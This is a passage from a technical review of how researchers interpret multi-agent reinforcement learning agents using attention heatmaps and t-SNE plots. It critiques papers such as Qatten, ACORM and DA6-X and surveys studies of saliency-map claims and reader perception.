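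One of the test environments, Rover-Tower, has four rovers and four towers, and pairs them at random in each episode. The rovers cannot see their surroundings, but the towers can locate the rovers and their destinations. Each tower can send its own rover one of five messages. The pair loses more reward the further the rover is from its destination. When Iqbal and Sha plotted the attention weights for one rover, they found a high weight on its paired tower and weights near zero on the other rovers. When they changed the pairing, the high weight moved to the new tower. Their caption reads "the Rover learns to attend to the correct tower".

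The heatmap shows that the critic, when it estimates a rover's future reward, gives most weight to what the paired tower observed and did. This makes sense, because the tower knows where the rover has to go. The acting rover has no attention module and cannot see any tower. The heatmap is also evidence of encoding, because the critic computes the weights from the agents' observations and actions, and the weights could not follow a random pairing unless those inputs carried information about it. The heatmap does not show whether the rover uses the tower's messages. The best evidence for that is the reward the rovers earn, because they have no other information to act on.

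Iqbal and Sha also trained a version with every attention weight fixed at 1/7, an equal share for each of the seven other agents. It did poorly on Rover-Tower. On a treasure-collecting task it was competitive with the full method, and on a navigation task it scored −1.76 against the full method's −1.74 (each ±0.05). Selective attention therefore helps training on Rover-Tower and makes little difference on the other two tasks. A heatmap from the navigation task might look just as striking, but training would work about as well without the preference it showed.

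### Qatten: shares of credit

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, used attention to build a mixing network for StarCraft teams. It computes the value for the team as

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx c(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{4} w_h \sum_i \lambda_{i,h}\, Q_i$$

where $c(s)$ is a number computed from the full state of the game, $\lambda_{i,h}$ is the attention weight of unit *i* in head *h*, and $w_h$ is a weight for the whole head, which equals 1 in the basic version. The query comes from the full state. The key comes from the unit's own features, such as its position, its health and the time until it can fire again.

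Each attention weight here has an unusually exact meaning because it multiplies a single number, $Q_i$. If $Q_i$ changes slightly, the team's value changes by $\sum_h w_h \lambda_{i,h}$ times as much. The same factor scales the correction that unit *i* receives when the team's estimate is wrong. A high weight therefore gives a unit a large share of the credit or blame, but it does not show that its teammates are watching it. Multiplying all of a unit's values by the same positive weight would not change which action has the highest value, so it would not change what the unit does in battle.

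Yang and colleagues show heatmaps for two maps. In the first, five Marines fight six, so an even share of attention would be 0.20 per Marine. Each of the four heads has its own colour scale. Together the scales run from 0.16 to 0.30, but the first head's covers only 0.17 to 0.24. The researchers say the weights are nearly equal because the Marines all play similar roles. They make one bolder claim, that the last surviving Marine has the highest weight late in the battle, which they think encourages units to stay alive. But if the state contains only zeros for dead units, as the observations do, then the four dead Marines have the same key and the same weight, and the survivor's weight can only be higher than, lower than or equal to theirs.

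On the second map, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight a slightly larger force. An even share of attention would be 0.125 per unit, but some weights reach about 0.8. Yang and colleagues compare the heatmap with plots of each unit's features and report that one head favours units that have just fired and two heads favour the Stalkers early in the battle. Neither observation accounts for $w_h$, which this version of Qatten learns. A head whose $w_h$ is close to zero contributes almost nothing, however uneven its attention weights are. The heatmap also comes from a team that won only 16% of its battles on this map, although QMIX won just 1%.

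### ACORM and the "injury-rescue" head

Hu and colleagues' ACORM paper uses its heatmap to support a more ambitious claim. The heatmap covers a single battle of the MMM2 squad, with four clusters instead of the default three. The query comes from the game state, and the keys and values come from the role vectors.

Hu and colleagues mainly observe that, in most heads, weights are similar for units within a cluster and clearly different between clusters. At step 10 the clusters are units 0 to 3 (two Marauders and two Marines); Marine 5 alone; Marines 4, 6, 7 and 8; and the Medivac alone. They conclude that the global state "has successfully attended to the learned role patterns".

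This pattern follows almost entirely from the clustering. The softmax divides every unit's exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels when we compare two units. With $z_i$ for the role vector of unit *i*, $W^K$ for the matrix that turns role vectors into keys, *q* for the query and *d* for its length, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad k_i - k_j = (z_i - z_j)\,W^K$$

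If two units have equal role vectors, the exponent is zero and their weights are equal in every head. This holds for any query and any matrices, including random, untrained ones. If the role vectors are close, the weights are close too, unless the query or the matrix is large enough to magnify the difference. An exponent of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.11, such as 0.100 against 0.090, while an exponent of 2 gives a ratio of 7.4. ACORM's contrastive loss makes role vectors similar within a cluster and dissimilar between clusters, so one would expect the weights to follow the same pattern anyway. Beyond this, the heatmap shows only that the trained module does not magnify the small differences within a cluster.

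The pattern also does not depend on the state, because units with equal role vectors would still have equal weights if we replaced the query with a constant. To show that the state attends to roles, the researchers would have to keep the role vectors fixed, change the state and check whether the weights change sensibly.

Hu and colleagues also interpret individual heads. They write that head 2 "evidently attends to the injury-rescue pattern", because its largest weights belong to the Medivac and to units with low health (Marauder 1 at step 4, Marine 5 at step 10, and Marines 3 to 7 at step 36). In most heads, the Marauders' weights start high and then fall, which the researchers interpret as the Marauders leading the early attack and gradually handing over to the Marines. At step 36, heads 0 and 1 give the highest weights to Marines 2, 3 and 5, followed by Marines 4, 6 and 7. The researchers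 think the first three are making the final attacks while the other three, which have low health, support them.

Injury is not the only possible explanation for the weights at step 10. Marine 5 and the Medivac are the only units that are each alone in a cluster, so the contrastive loss pushes every other unit's role vector away from theirs. Vectors that stand apart from the rest tend to get unusually high or unusually low weights. Head 2 may therefore give high weights to outliers, whether or not they are hurt. The pattern at step 36 rules out few explanations, because five Marines and the Medivac make up six of the ten units.

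The readings of step 36 are also hard to reconcile. In the account of head 2, Marines 3 and 5 are low-health units, but in the account of heads 0 and 1 they are among the main attackers, and the low-health units are Marines 4, 6 and 7. A wounded Marine can still attack, but if a high weight can mean "needs rescue" in one head and "leads the assault" in another, for the same unit at the same moment, we can't tell which from the weight alone.

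In ACORM, an attention weight only helps to set the weights of the mixing network, whereas in Qatten it multiplies a unit's value. Hu and colleagues write in their caption that a higher attention weight means a larger contribution by that role to value decomposition, which is the division of the team's value among its units. Strictly, it means a larger share in one input to the network that sets the division, so a high attention weight for the Medivac could lower the Medivac's share of the credit.

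### Attention inside the acting policy

Motokawa and Sugawara have designed a series of policies in which each agent uses attention while it acts. The first, MAT-DQN, put a transformer into the network that chooses the agent's actions. They followed it with DA3-X, for agents with noisy observations (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2022), and *eDA3-X* analysed attention to positions and to separate input channels (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023). The clearest published numbers come from a related design, DA6-X, introduced in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023).

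In their test game, eight agents collect objects on a 25-by-25 grid, and each sees only a 7-by-7 window. The agents come in four types with different assignments. A type B agent earns reward for triangles in the upper right and lower left. A type C agent earns reward for triangles and stars, but only in the upper half. The two types therefore compete only in the upper right.

A DA6-X agent first computes a summary of its position on the grid. An attention module then combines this summary with the agent's local view, and the module's output determines the agent's action. The researchers built four scenes in which a type B agent sees two triangles, one closer than the other, with or without a type C agent near the closer one.

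| Region | Type C agent nearby | Weights reported | Type B agent moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | No | Closer triangle 0.177, farther 0.089 | Closer triangle |
| Lower left | No | Closer triangle 0.229, farther 0.197 | Closer triangle |
| Upper right | Yes | Type C agent 0.128 | Farther triangle |
| Lower left | Yes | Type C agent 0.106 | Closer triangle |

Motokawa and Sugawara take the drop from 0.128 to 0.106 as confirmation that the type B agent has learned when the other agent is worth coordinating with.

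The last column is good evidence for something close to this. When the researchers changed the agent's position on the grid but kept its local view the same, its move changed. This intervention shows that the policy uses the agent's position when a type C agent is nearby. The attention weights add much less evidence, since the researchers rely on a difference of 0.022. With no type C agent in sight, the same change of region raised the weight on the farther triangle by 0.108, about five times as much, but the agent's move stayed the same.

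In a second set of scenes, the policy also receives the positions of all the objects on the grid. The two triangles are now equally far away. The type C agent on the right gets a weight of 0.062, and the type B agent goes left. When the researchers add seven objects out of sight to the right, the weight on the type C agent doubles to 0.124 and the type B agent goes right, competing with it. That weight is close to the 0.128 in the earlier scene where the type B agent gave way. The two weights come from separately trained networks and may not be strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the heatmaps could not have told whether the type B agent would give way or compete.

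A heatmap can also miss information that changes what an agent does. The older DA3-X design, when given the agent's position, adds it after the attention module, so an agent could go left in one region and right in another with exactly the same heatmap. Motokawa and Sugawara rightly present this as an advantage of DA6-X, where the position can affect the attention weights. When given their position, DA6-X agents also earned a higher average reward than DA3-X agents (450 against 398). The researchers acknowledge that they have shown interpretability only qualitatively, and that the lack of a quantitative test "may be fatal in critical applications" such as self-driving.

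### Attention weights as social influence

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) treat attention weights as a measure of whose opinions influence an agent. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, they simulated a network of 1,000 agents that guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. About 14% receive a noisy private hint. In each of 20 rounds, an agent sees its neighbours' previous guesses, then guesses again or abstains. It earns reward partly for being right and partly for agreeing with its neighbours. The attention module is part of the acting policy and combines the neighbours' guesses with the agent's own previous guess.

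The network copies part of the social media platform Bluesky, with 1,000 accounts from its machine learning community and 14,559 links between them. For each link the researchers calculated what fraction of one user's posts the other had liked, and then scaled these figures so that each user's outgoing weights add up to one. They compared the result with the simulated agents' attention weights, using a score for how important an account looks to those who follow it:

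$$C(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_j\, w_{ji}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of agents that observe agent *i*, $m_j$ is the number of agents that *j* observes, and $w_{ji}$ is the average weight that *j* gives to *i*. If *j* observes ten agents and gives *i* a weight of 0.2, that link counts as 2, or twice an even share. If every agent divides its attention evenly, every score is 1. The simulated scores matched the real ones best when agreement with neighbours made up 80% of the reward. Seier and colleagues conclude that strongly conforming agents come closest to the people in their data.

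This is a much better test than a heatmap next to a screenshot, because the likes come from outside the model. But it is still limited, because the researchers compared the spread of scores among accounts with the same number of incoming links, which could match even if the model gave the wrong accounts high scores. Giving every neighbour equal weight also did well on a simpler measure of error. The model was a poor fit for a second network, of members of the US Congress on X/Twitter, which Seier and colleagues attribute to political motives that the model leaves out.

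Inferring influence from attention weights is easier to defend here than in the StarCraft papers. Seier and colleagues computed the weights both as an average over simulated episodes and with all the neighbours' guesses set equal. The two sets differed by a median of about 1%, which suggests that the weights depend mainly on who the neighbours are and hardly at all on what they guess. If the value vector is also a linear function of the guess plus a neighbour-specific term, as the description of the model suggests, then changing neighbour *j*'s guess from 0 to 1 changes the attention output of agent *i* by roughly $w_{ij}$ times a vector that is the same for all neighbours. A neighbour with twice the weight therefore moves the output about twice as far. The later layers determine whether agent *i*'s own guess also changes, and one could check this by changing a neighbour's guess in the simulation.

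### The arithmetic behind a dark cell

Most designs have no such simple relation, because the heatmap leaves out the value vectors, which differ in length as well as direction. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 10 contributes a vector of length 1, while a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.9. The second weight's cell would be far darker in the heatmap, although its contribution is slightly smaller.

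Researchers could instead plot the length of each product $\alpha_j v_j$, which requires no new training. This would account for the length of the value vectors but not for how later layers use them. For example, if the long vector is (0, 10), the short one is (1, 0), and the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the agent with the longer contribution has no effect.

Different attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose two agents both have the value vector (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1). The weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.79, 0.01, 0.2) both give the output (0.8, 0.2), so the rest of the network receives the same vector in either case. Yet the first two agents would appear equally important in a heatmap of the first set of weights, while the second agent would hardly appear to matter in a heatmap of the other set. The output determines only the combined weight of those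 two agents, which is 0.8.

Equal value vectors are the simplest case of a more general problem. Two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ give the same output when

$$\sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j) = 0$$

The second condition holds because both sets of weights add up to one. If each value vector has *m* numbers, the two conditions give *m* + 1 equations in *n* unknowns, one difference for each input. When *n* is greater than *m* + 1, these equations always have nonzero solutions. A softmax gives every input a weight above zero, so a small enough step along such a solution produces another valid set of weights. The weights are then not identifiable from the output and the value vectors.

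In Qatten, different attention weights can produce the same output because each value vector is a single number. If three units have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2. The same problem arises in the opinion model, whose attention module works with vectors of eight numbers. An average agent has about 16 inputs, counting its own previous guess, which leaves seven independent directions in which the weights could change without changing the output. Seier and colleagues say that influence weights "cannot, in general, be uniquely inferred", but they give a different reason, that attention weights vary with the neighbours' guesses.

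In small teams, usually only one set of attention weights can produce a given output, because there are few inputs and the value vectors are long. ACORM has ten units. Even if its four heads split the 128 attention dimensions between them, each value vector has 32 numbers. Together with the requirement that the weights sum to one, this gives 33 equations for ten unknowns, so the weights are unique unless the value vectors happen to be affinely dependent. The main exception is when two units have almost the same value vector. Shifting weight from one to the other then hardly changes the output, and ACORM's training encourages such near-duplicates within each cluster.

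A good defense of heatmaps is that the trained model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. In ACORM, the keys and the value vectors both come from the role vectors, so two units with identical role vectors must have identical weights, and (0.79, 0.01, 0.2) is impossible. Where the keys differ, a ratio of 79 to 1 requires a gap of 4.4 between the two softmax inputs. The network also uses the same matrices in every situation, so changing them to produce the alternative weights at one moment would alter the weights at other moments, when the agents' value vectors are not equal. This defense is weaker for Qatten, which computes its keys and values in separate networks, so two Marines can easily have the same value and different weights.

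The defender can add that two sets of weights that give the same output at one moment may respond differently to a change. In the example above, if the second agent's value vector changes and the weights stay fixed, the output moves by 0.4 times the change under the first set and by 0.01 times under the second. So the weights carry information about what would happen if an agent did something different, but a change in what an agent observes or does normally changes its key too, and therefore all the weights. The eDA3-X paper cites three papers from 2019 that dispute whether attention explains anything in language processing. Researchers in that field have since tested such arguments by experiment.

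I expect identifiability to matter less in practice than value length, at least for small teams, because weights are non-identifiable only with many inputs or low-dimensional value vectors. Value vectors can differ in length in a team of any size.

### Which head, which moment

Even a weight that measures influence well can mislead if researchers choose it from many others. With four heads and ten units, ACORM produces 40 weights at every step, or 120 over the three steps that Hu and colleagues discuss. If the weights in each head were in random order, the chance that the Medivac and one particular injured unit would take the top two places would be 1 in 45 for a given head, and about 9% for at least one of four independent heads. The chance grows with every other interpretation that the researchers would have accepted. Head 2 fits the same interpretation at three different steps, which is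 some evidence for it, but a unit's role vector may change little from one step to the next, so the three steps are not independent.

Printing every step, as Yang and colleagues did for Qatten, avoids having to choose a moment, but steady trends can then produce misleading correlations. Marines without a Medivac cannot regain health, so any weight that drifts steadily up or down during a battle will correlate with their health, whether or not health affects it. The weight will also correlate with anything else that changes steadily, such as the number of dead units.

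A head's number identifies it only within one trained network. Each head starts from its own random matrices, and if we swapped two heads, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines them, the network would compute the same output. Hu and colleagues' head 2 could appear as head 0 after training with another random seed, or not appear at all. A stronger test would be to identify the head that follows injuries in one set of battles, check whether it still does so in a new set, and then look for a similar head in networks trained with other seeds.

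Summaries over many moments avoid some of these problems. Seier and colleagues averaged their weights over 4,000 steps. Iqbal and Sha calculated the entropy of the weights in each head, $-\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$, which is zero when one agent has all the weight and highest when all have equal shares. For seven other agents, the maximum is $\log 7$, or about 1.95. They plotted the entropy throughout training for all four rovers and all four heads, and found that each rover used a different combination of heads. Entropy doesn't identify which agent has the weight, but it shows whether a sharp heatmap is typical of a head or comes from an unusual moment.

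## Surveys of how such pictures are used and studies of people reading them

The papers discussed so far are individual cases, so they do not show how often researchers test the conclusions they draw from a picture. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often they do so for a related kind of picture, the saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over an agent's view of a game. Its strongest colours mark the parts of the screen that matter most to the network's output.

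### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers that cite the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. A Jacobian map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. A perturbation map shows how much the policy's output changes when researchers blur each region in turn. An object map shows the same when they cover up each object in turn, and an attention map shows the weights of an attention module. In 11 of the papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps.

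| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that offer an explanation | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims equate the highlighted area with what the agent is focusing on. Forty (87%) also include an explanation of what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. Only three (7%) come with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

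These claims are less independent than the totals suggest. Of the 46, 17 come from one 2018 paper by Zhao Yang and colleagues, and all nine attention claims come from two 2019 papers, one by Mott and colleagues and one by Nikulin and colleagues (see the full list in the appendix). The finding that none of the nine was tested therefore reflects the practice of only two groups of researchers. Even nine independent claims would be weak evidence about attention maps, because if as many as 28% of such claims were tested, a sample of nine would still contain no tested claims about one time in twenty. The result across all 46 claims is more solid, because nine of the 11 papers tested none of their claims.

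Every claim on the list concerns an Atari game with a single learning agent, so the survey does not give a rate for papers on teams. The multi-agent papers in the last two sections can't provide one either, because they are not a random sample. Some of them did more than the typical Atari paper. Iqbal and Sha changed which tower belonged to which rover, and Motokawa and Sugawara built scenes that differed in one respect at a time.

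Perturbation saliency maps also differ from t-SNE plots and attention heatmaps in that they record how the network responds when its input changes. Atrey and colleagues warn that this response may mean little when the input is a blurred screen, an image the game would never produce. But t-SNE plots and attention heatmaps don't record any such response, so claims based on them need further tests at least as much as claims based on perturbation maps do.

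### Claims that no result could contradict

Besides the missing tests, Atrey and colleagues object to the wording of many claims, first because it is subjective. One claim on their list is that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", because the highlighted area moves from the other cars to the mileage board when 13 cars remain to be passed. Another reader could say that the agent is checking its progress, or that the changing digits simply have a large effect on the network. The map can't be used to decide between these readings, because it comes with no definition of celebrating and no way to measure it.

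Atrey and colleagues' second criticism is that some claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be false. Their example comes from *Graying the black box*, which also contains some of the early t-SNE maps of Atari agents. In the game Seaquest, the player's submarine should rescue divers and shoot enemies. The paper states that a diver visible in the saliency map is "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues do not see how anyone could falsify a claim about misunderstanding.

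That criticism is a little too harsh, since the claim can be made testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy at the same spot should hardly change its action probabilities. If the agent fires at the enemy but not at the diver, the claim is false. However, the original wording does not imply this prediction, so an author could still say the agent misunderstands divers whatever the result.

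To force such commitments, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

$$\{\text{concept set } X\} \text{ is salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

Their own example is from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and can score well by opening a tunnel through the wall. A popular reading of the saliency maps is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In the template this becomes: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle so as to hit the ball towards it. The claim now has a consequence that can fail, namely that the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. (It did not do so reliably when they moved it.)

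The template is also useful for teams, partly because it exposes gaps in claims. Hu and colleagues claim that head 2 of ACORM's attention module attends to an "injury-rescue pattern". Here *X* is the Medivac and the hurt units, and *R* is some representation of injury, but they name no behaviour *B* that results from the head. The head belongs to the mixing network, which is not used during the battle, so the claim would have to be about training, for example that hurt Marines learn to withdraw sooner with this head than without it.

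Their t-SNE plot fits the template more easily: Marines 3 and 5 are separate from the attackers, so the hidden states have come to encode injury, which makes hurt Marines hold back. Researchers could check this by replaying the same battle with Marine 3 at full health. If its hidden state stays where it was, the plot was not showing injury. If its hidden state moves towards the attackers' but the Marine still holds back, the network encodes injury without using it for this decision.

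The template still has two weaknesses. Salience never implies that an agent has learned anything, so the whole line is better read as a conjecture, even though the arrow looks like a logical implication. The template also doesn't limit how many conjectures an author may try before publishing the one that fits.

### How researchers use t-SNE and its relatives

t-SNE belongs to a family of methods called dimensionality reduction, which turn long vectors into points with two or three coordinates. Its closest relative is UMAP, introduced in 2018, which also tries to keep near neighbours together. Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and simpler. It projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, so large distances survive better. Two surveys examine what researchers do with the resulting plots, although neither covers reinforcement learning.

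In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) analysed the citations of 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and found that t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods. They then closely read 71 papers that contained dimensionality reduction plots: 20 from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. Of these, 46 (65%) compared several clusters, 34 (48%) gave meaning to whole regions or axes of the plot, and 29 (41%) related positions to another variable, usually shown by colour.

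Researchers most often used these plots to confirm what they expected, although a textbook would describe the plots as tools for exploration. The researchers expected their data to separate known groups, saw separate groups in the plot and took this as proof, in effect using the plot as an informal statistical test. The t-SNE plots of role vectors in the ACORM and R3DM papers serve the same purpose.

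One chemistry paper shows how such a test can go wrong. Nurani and colleagues tried to distinguish three species of turmeric by their chemical spectra. PCA did not separate the species clearly, and the paper does not print that plot. The researchers then used a method that takes the species labels as input, and it did separate them. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method is designed to find directions that separate the labelled groups. JaxAHT's plot of teammates has the same problem, because it is based on a classifier trained to tell those teammates apart.

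Cashman and colleagues describe misreadings as common but do not count them. The typical error was to interpret the distance between clusters in plots that do not preserve it. They also note that papers usually name their software but not settings such as the perplexity. Most authors probably used the defaults, but a reader cannot tell them from those who tried many settings and kept the best-looking plot.

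In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) counted misuse of the two methods in 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Two coders recorded what each paper used its plots for and compared this with earlier evidence on what each method does well. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, comparing cluster densities, or judging how far apart known classes lie.

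Most papers used a suitable method when the task was to find neighbours, outliers or clusters. For other tasks the proportion was much lower, and t-SNE was misused more often than any other method. The pattern persisted in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP. About 44% of papers gave no reason for their choice of method. One stated reason was that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, which is backwards, because a non-convex cost allows different random starts to produce different pictures.

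These figures measure how often researchers risked a false conclusion, whether or not they reached one. A paper counts as misuse if it compares distances in a t-SNE plot, even if those distances happen to be right. The categories also involve judgement, and the two coders' agreement before they discussed their differences was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

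The judgement about known classes matters most for plots of agents, because these can be coloured by role, teammate or action, which are all known classes. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE can show fairly well whether classes mix, but it exaggerates the distance between them. By this standard, Yang, Jeong and colleagues' plot of cooking partners can show that some partners overlap without the guided encoder, but not how different the partners are, which they measured with the silhouette score.

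To find out why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use these methods and eight who study them. Five of the 12 users had started using t-SNE or UMAP on the advice of colleagues, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Five of the eight experts blamed software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but the reasons plausibly apply to multi-agent research too, where authors also borrow each other's figures.

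### What readers take from a picture

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested how heatmaps affect the people who look at them, which surveys of published papers cannot show. Their 180 volunteers came from a university's psychology subject pool, and none had a background in machine learning. The volunteers studied a network that identifies birds in photographs. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned the volunteers to nine groups. Five groups saw the network's answers with heatmaps, each group's made by a different method. Three groups saw other kinds of explanation, and one group saw only the answers.

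The volunteers then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. This is a better measure than asking whether an explanation seems convincing, because the predictions can be checked against the network's answers. The groups with heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Two of the other kinds of explanation did help. One reports how much a named concept, such as stripes, counted towards an answer, and the other shows what change to an image would have changed the answer.

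The volunteers also rated the usefulness of their explanations from 0 to 9. The average ratings were 1.5 to 2.1 for the five kinds of heatmap and 6.1 to 7.4 for the other three kinds of explanation. In a further test, volunteers rated the reliability of three networks of different quality, and the heatmaps again gave no advantage over seeing the answers alone.

The experiment does not support a claim as broad as the paper's title. The five methods are saliency methods for images, such as Grad-CAM, which Akula and Zhu call attention maps because they highlight regions. None of them displays the weights of an attention module. The paper also gives no figures for its main comparison. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people, and a heatmap would have had to raise scores by about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of producing a significant difference. The study could easily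 have missed a modest benefit. Novices looking at birds may also read heatmaps differently from researchers who know a game well.

The design would work well for teams of agents. Researchers could show people an attention heatmap from the middle of a game and ask what the agent will do next, with a control group that sees only the game. Motokawa and Sugawara's scenes suggest that some heatmaps would not help people predict the move, since nearly equal weights appeared alongside opposite moves.

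Jeon and colleagues summarise a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which participants identified clusters in scatter plots best with t-SNE and UMAP but compared distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. Readers can therefore do well at identifying clusters, the task for which t-SNE is suited. However, in *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering*, Yang, Jeon and Seo (2024) asked participants to group the points in scatter plots of different sizes, and found that size alone significantly changed the groups they saw. The same t-SNE plot may therefore seem to contain different clusters in a narrow journal column and on a projector screen.

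In a user study reported in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred visually interesting projections to faithful ones, especially when the points had coloured labels and the viewing time was short. Reviewers see figures in conference papers under roughly these conditions. *DumbleDR* (Morariu, Bibal and colleagues, 2021) asked people to pick out "good" and "misleading" plots of the same image data. Jeon and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that clear separation between clusters drives these preferences.

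### Choosing the frame, the seed and the colours

Authors like the same kinds of plots as their readers, and they choose which ones to show. Eight of the 12 users whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand until the plot looked interpretable or pleasing, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a researcher who believes that a team has roles will naturally blame the settings when a plot shows no clusters.

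A battle of 40 steps, plotted at each step with five random seeds for t-SNE and three perplexities, gives 600 plots. Suppose only one plot in 100 shows, by accident, a split that matches something in the game. Many of the plots resemble one another, but even if they amount to just 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one shows such a split is 63%. The reader sees one plot and cannot tell whether it is typical.

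Authors also choose which variable to colour the points by. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classes are Not Clusters* that a single class can consist of several clusters in the original data, and that several classes can share one cluster. Seven Marines can therefore form two clumps without the plot being wrong about unit type. An author who then recolours the points by health to make the colours match the clumps has changed the hypothesis after seeing the result.

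Part of the choice can be checked without looking at a plot at all. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose a score for the neighbour relations that t-SNE computes before it arranges any points. For point *i* with label $l_i$,

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\, l_j = l_i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the neighbours of *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the probability that t-SNE assigns to the pair. The score is the share of a point's neighbour weight that goes to points with its own label. It depends on the perplexity but not on the random seed, which only affects the layout. If the score is low, a clean separation on the page is an artefact of the layout. If it is high and the plot shows no separation, the layout has lost something.

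The score should be compared with the score that equal neighbour weights would give. In the MMM2 squad, six of a Marine's nine possible neighbours are also Marines, so equal weights would give a Marine a score of 0.67. A score of 0.7 would therefore be almost no evidence that the vectors separate Marines from the other units.

Authors can also test whether people see the pattern in a picture without being told what it is. If a t-SNE plot shows seven Marines, two of them badly hurt, there are 21 ways to colour two of the seven points. An author could print all 21 and ask a colleague which one shows the most distinct pair. If position has nothing to do with injury, the colleague will pick the true version one time in 21. The test works only if the author fixes the moment, the seed, the perplexity and the question about injury in advance. A single success would still be modest evidence, but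 repeating the test over 20 battles chosen at random would be much more convincing than a carefully selected screenshot.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Researchers still have reason to make these pictures. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but unreliable as explanations, and the claims they list include a good example of exploratory use. Annasamy and Sycara's visualisations of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man suggested that it had memorised positions instead of learning to look for pellets. To test this, they added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent left it uneaten and continued along its usual route. They might not have thought of this test without the visualisations, which alone would have left memorisation as just one plausible explanation.

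Other sciences also use plots to explore data and other methods to test what the plots suggest. In one paper that Cashman and colleagues read, Philipsen and colleagues used PCA on chemical measurements of fly brains to see which molecules might respond to a drug. They then measured the level of each candidate molecule and analysed the changes statistically, because the plot alone was hard to interpret precisely. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data but warns that it easily misleads people who do not understand how it works.

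Bergam and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter, who argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable even for exploration. This objection matters when false leads take a long time to check. In a biology laboratory, for example, following up one cluster may take months. In a game simulator, researchers can change a Marine's health and run the battle again, so checking a lead often takes only an afternoon, and even unreliable hints are worth having.

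A more serious problem with using pictures to explore is that they leave information out. A fact stored in one or two of a vector's numbers hardly affects a t-SNE plot, so researchers who test only what the plot suggests may never look for it.

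## Mathematical results on what a t-SNE plot can show

Researchers who use a t-SNE plot to find hypotheses to test still need to know which of its features come from the data. Mathematicians have proved that under some conditions, clusters in the original vectors must appear in the plot, but also that clear clusters in the plot can come from vectors that barely cluster. These theorems cover only the step from the vectors to the plot. They bear on whether a policy's internal vectors encode something, but no theorem about t-SNE can show that the policy uses it.

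### Clusters that must appear in the plot

Shaham and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, proved an early guarantee for SNE, the method from which t-SNE developed. If the original clusters are far enough apart, the layout with the lowest loss keeps them apart. But the algorithm moves points in small steps and may stop at a worse layout, so Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied those steps.

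Their theorem covers early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the algorithm multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a factor $\alpha$. It has three conditions. Any two points in the same cluster need a $p_{ij}$ of at least $1/(10nm)$, where *n* is the number of points and *m* the size of the cluster. All points must start in a tiny square around the origin. And the step size *h* must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{100} \;\le\; \alpha h \sum_{j \text{ in the cluster of } i} p_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{9}{10}$$

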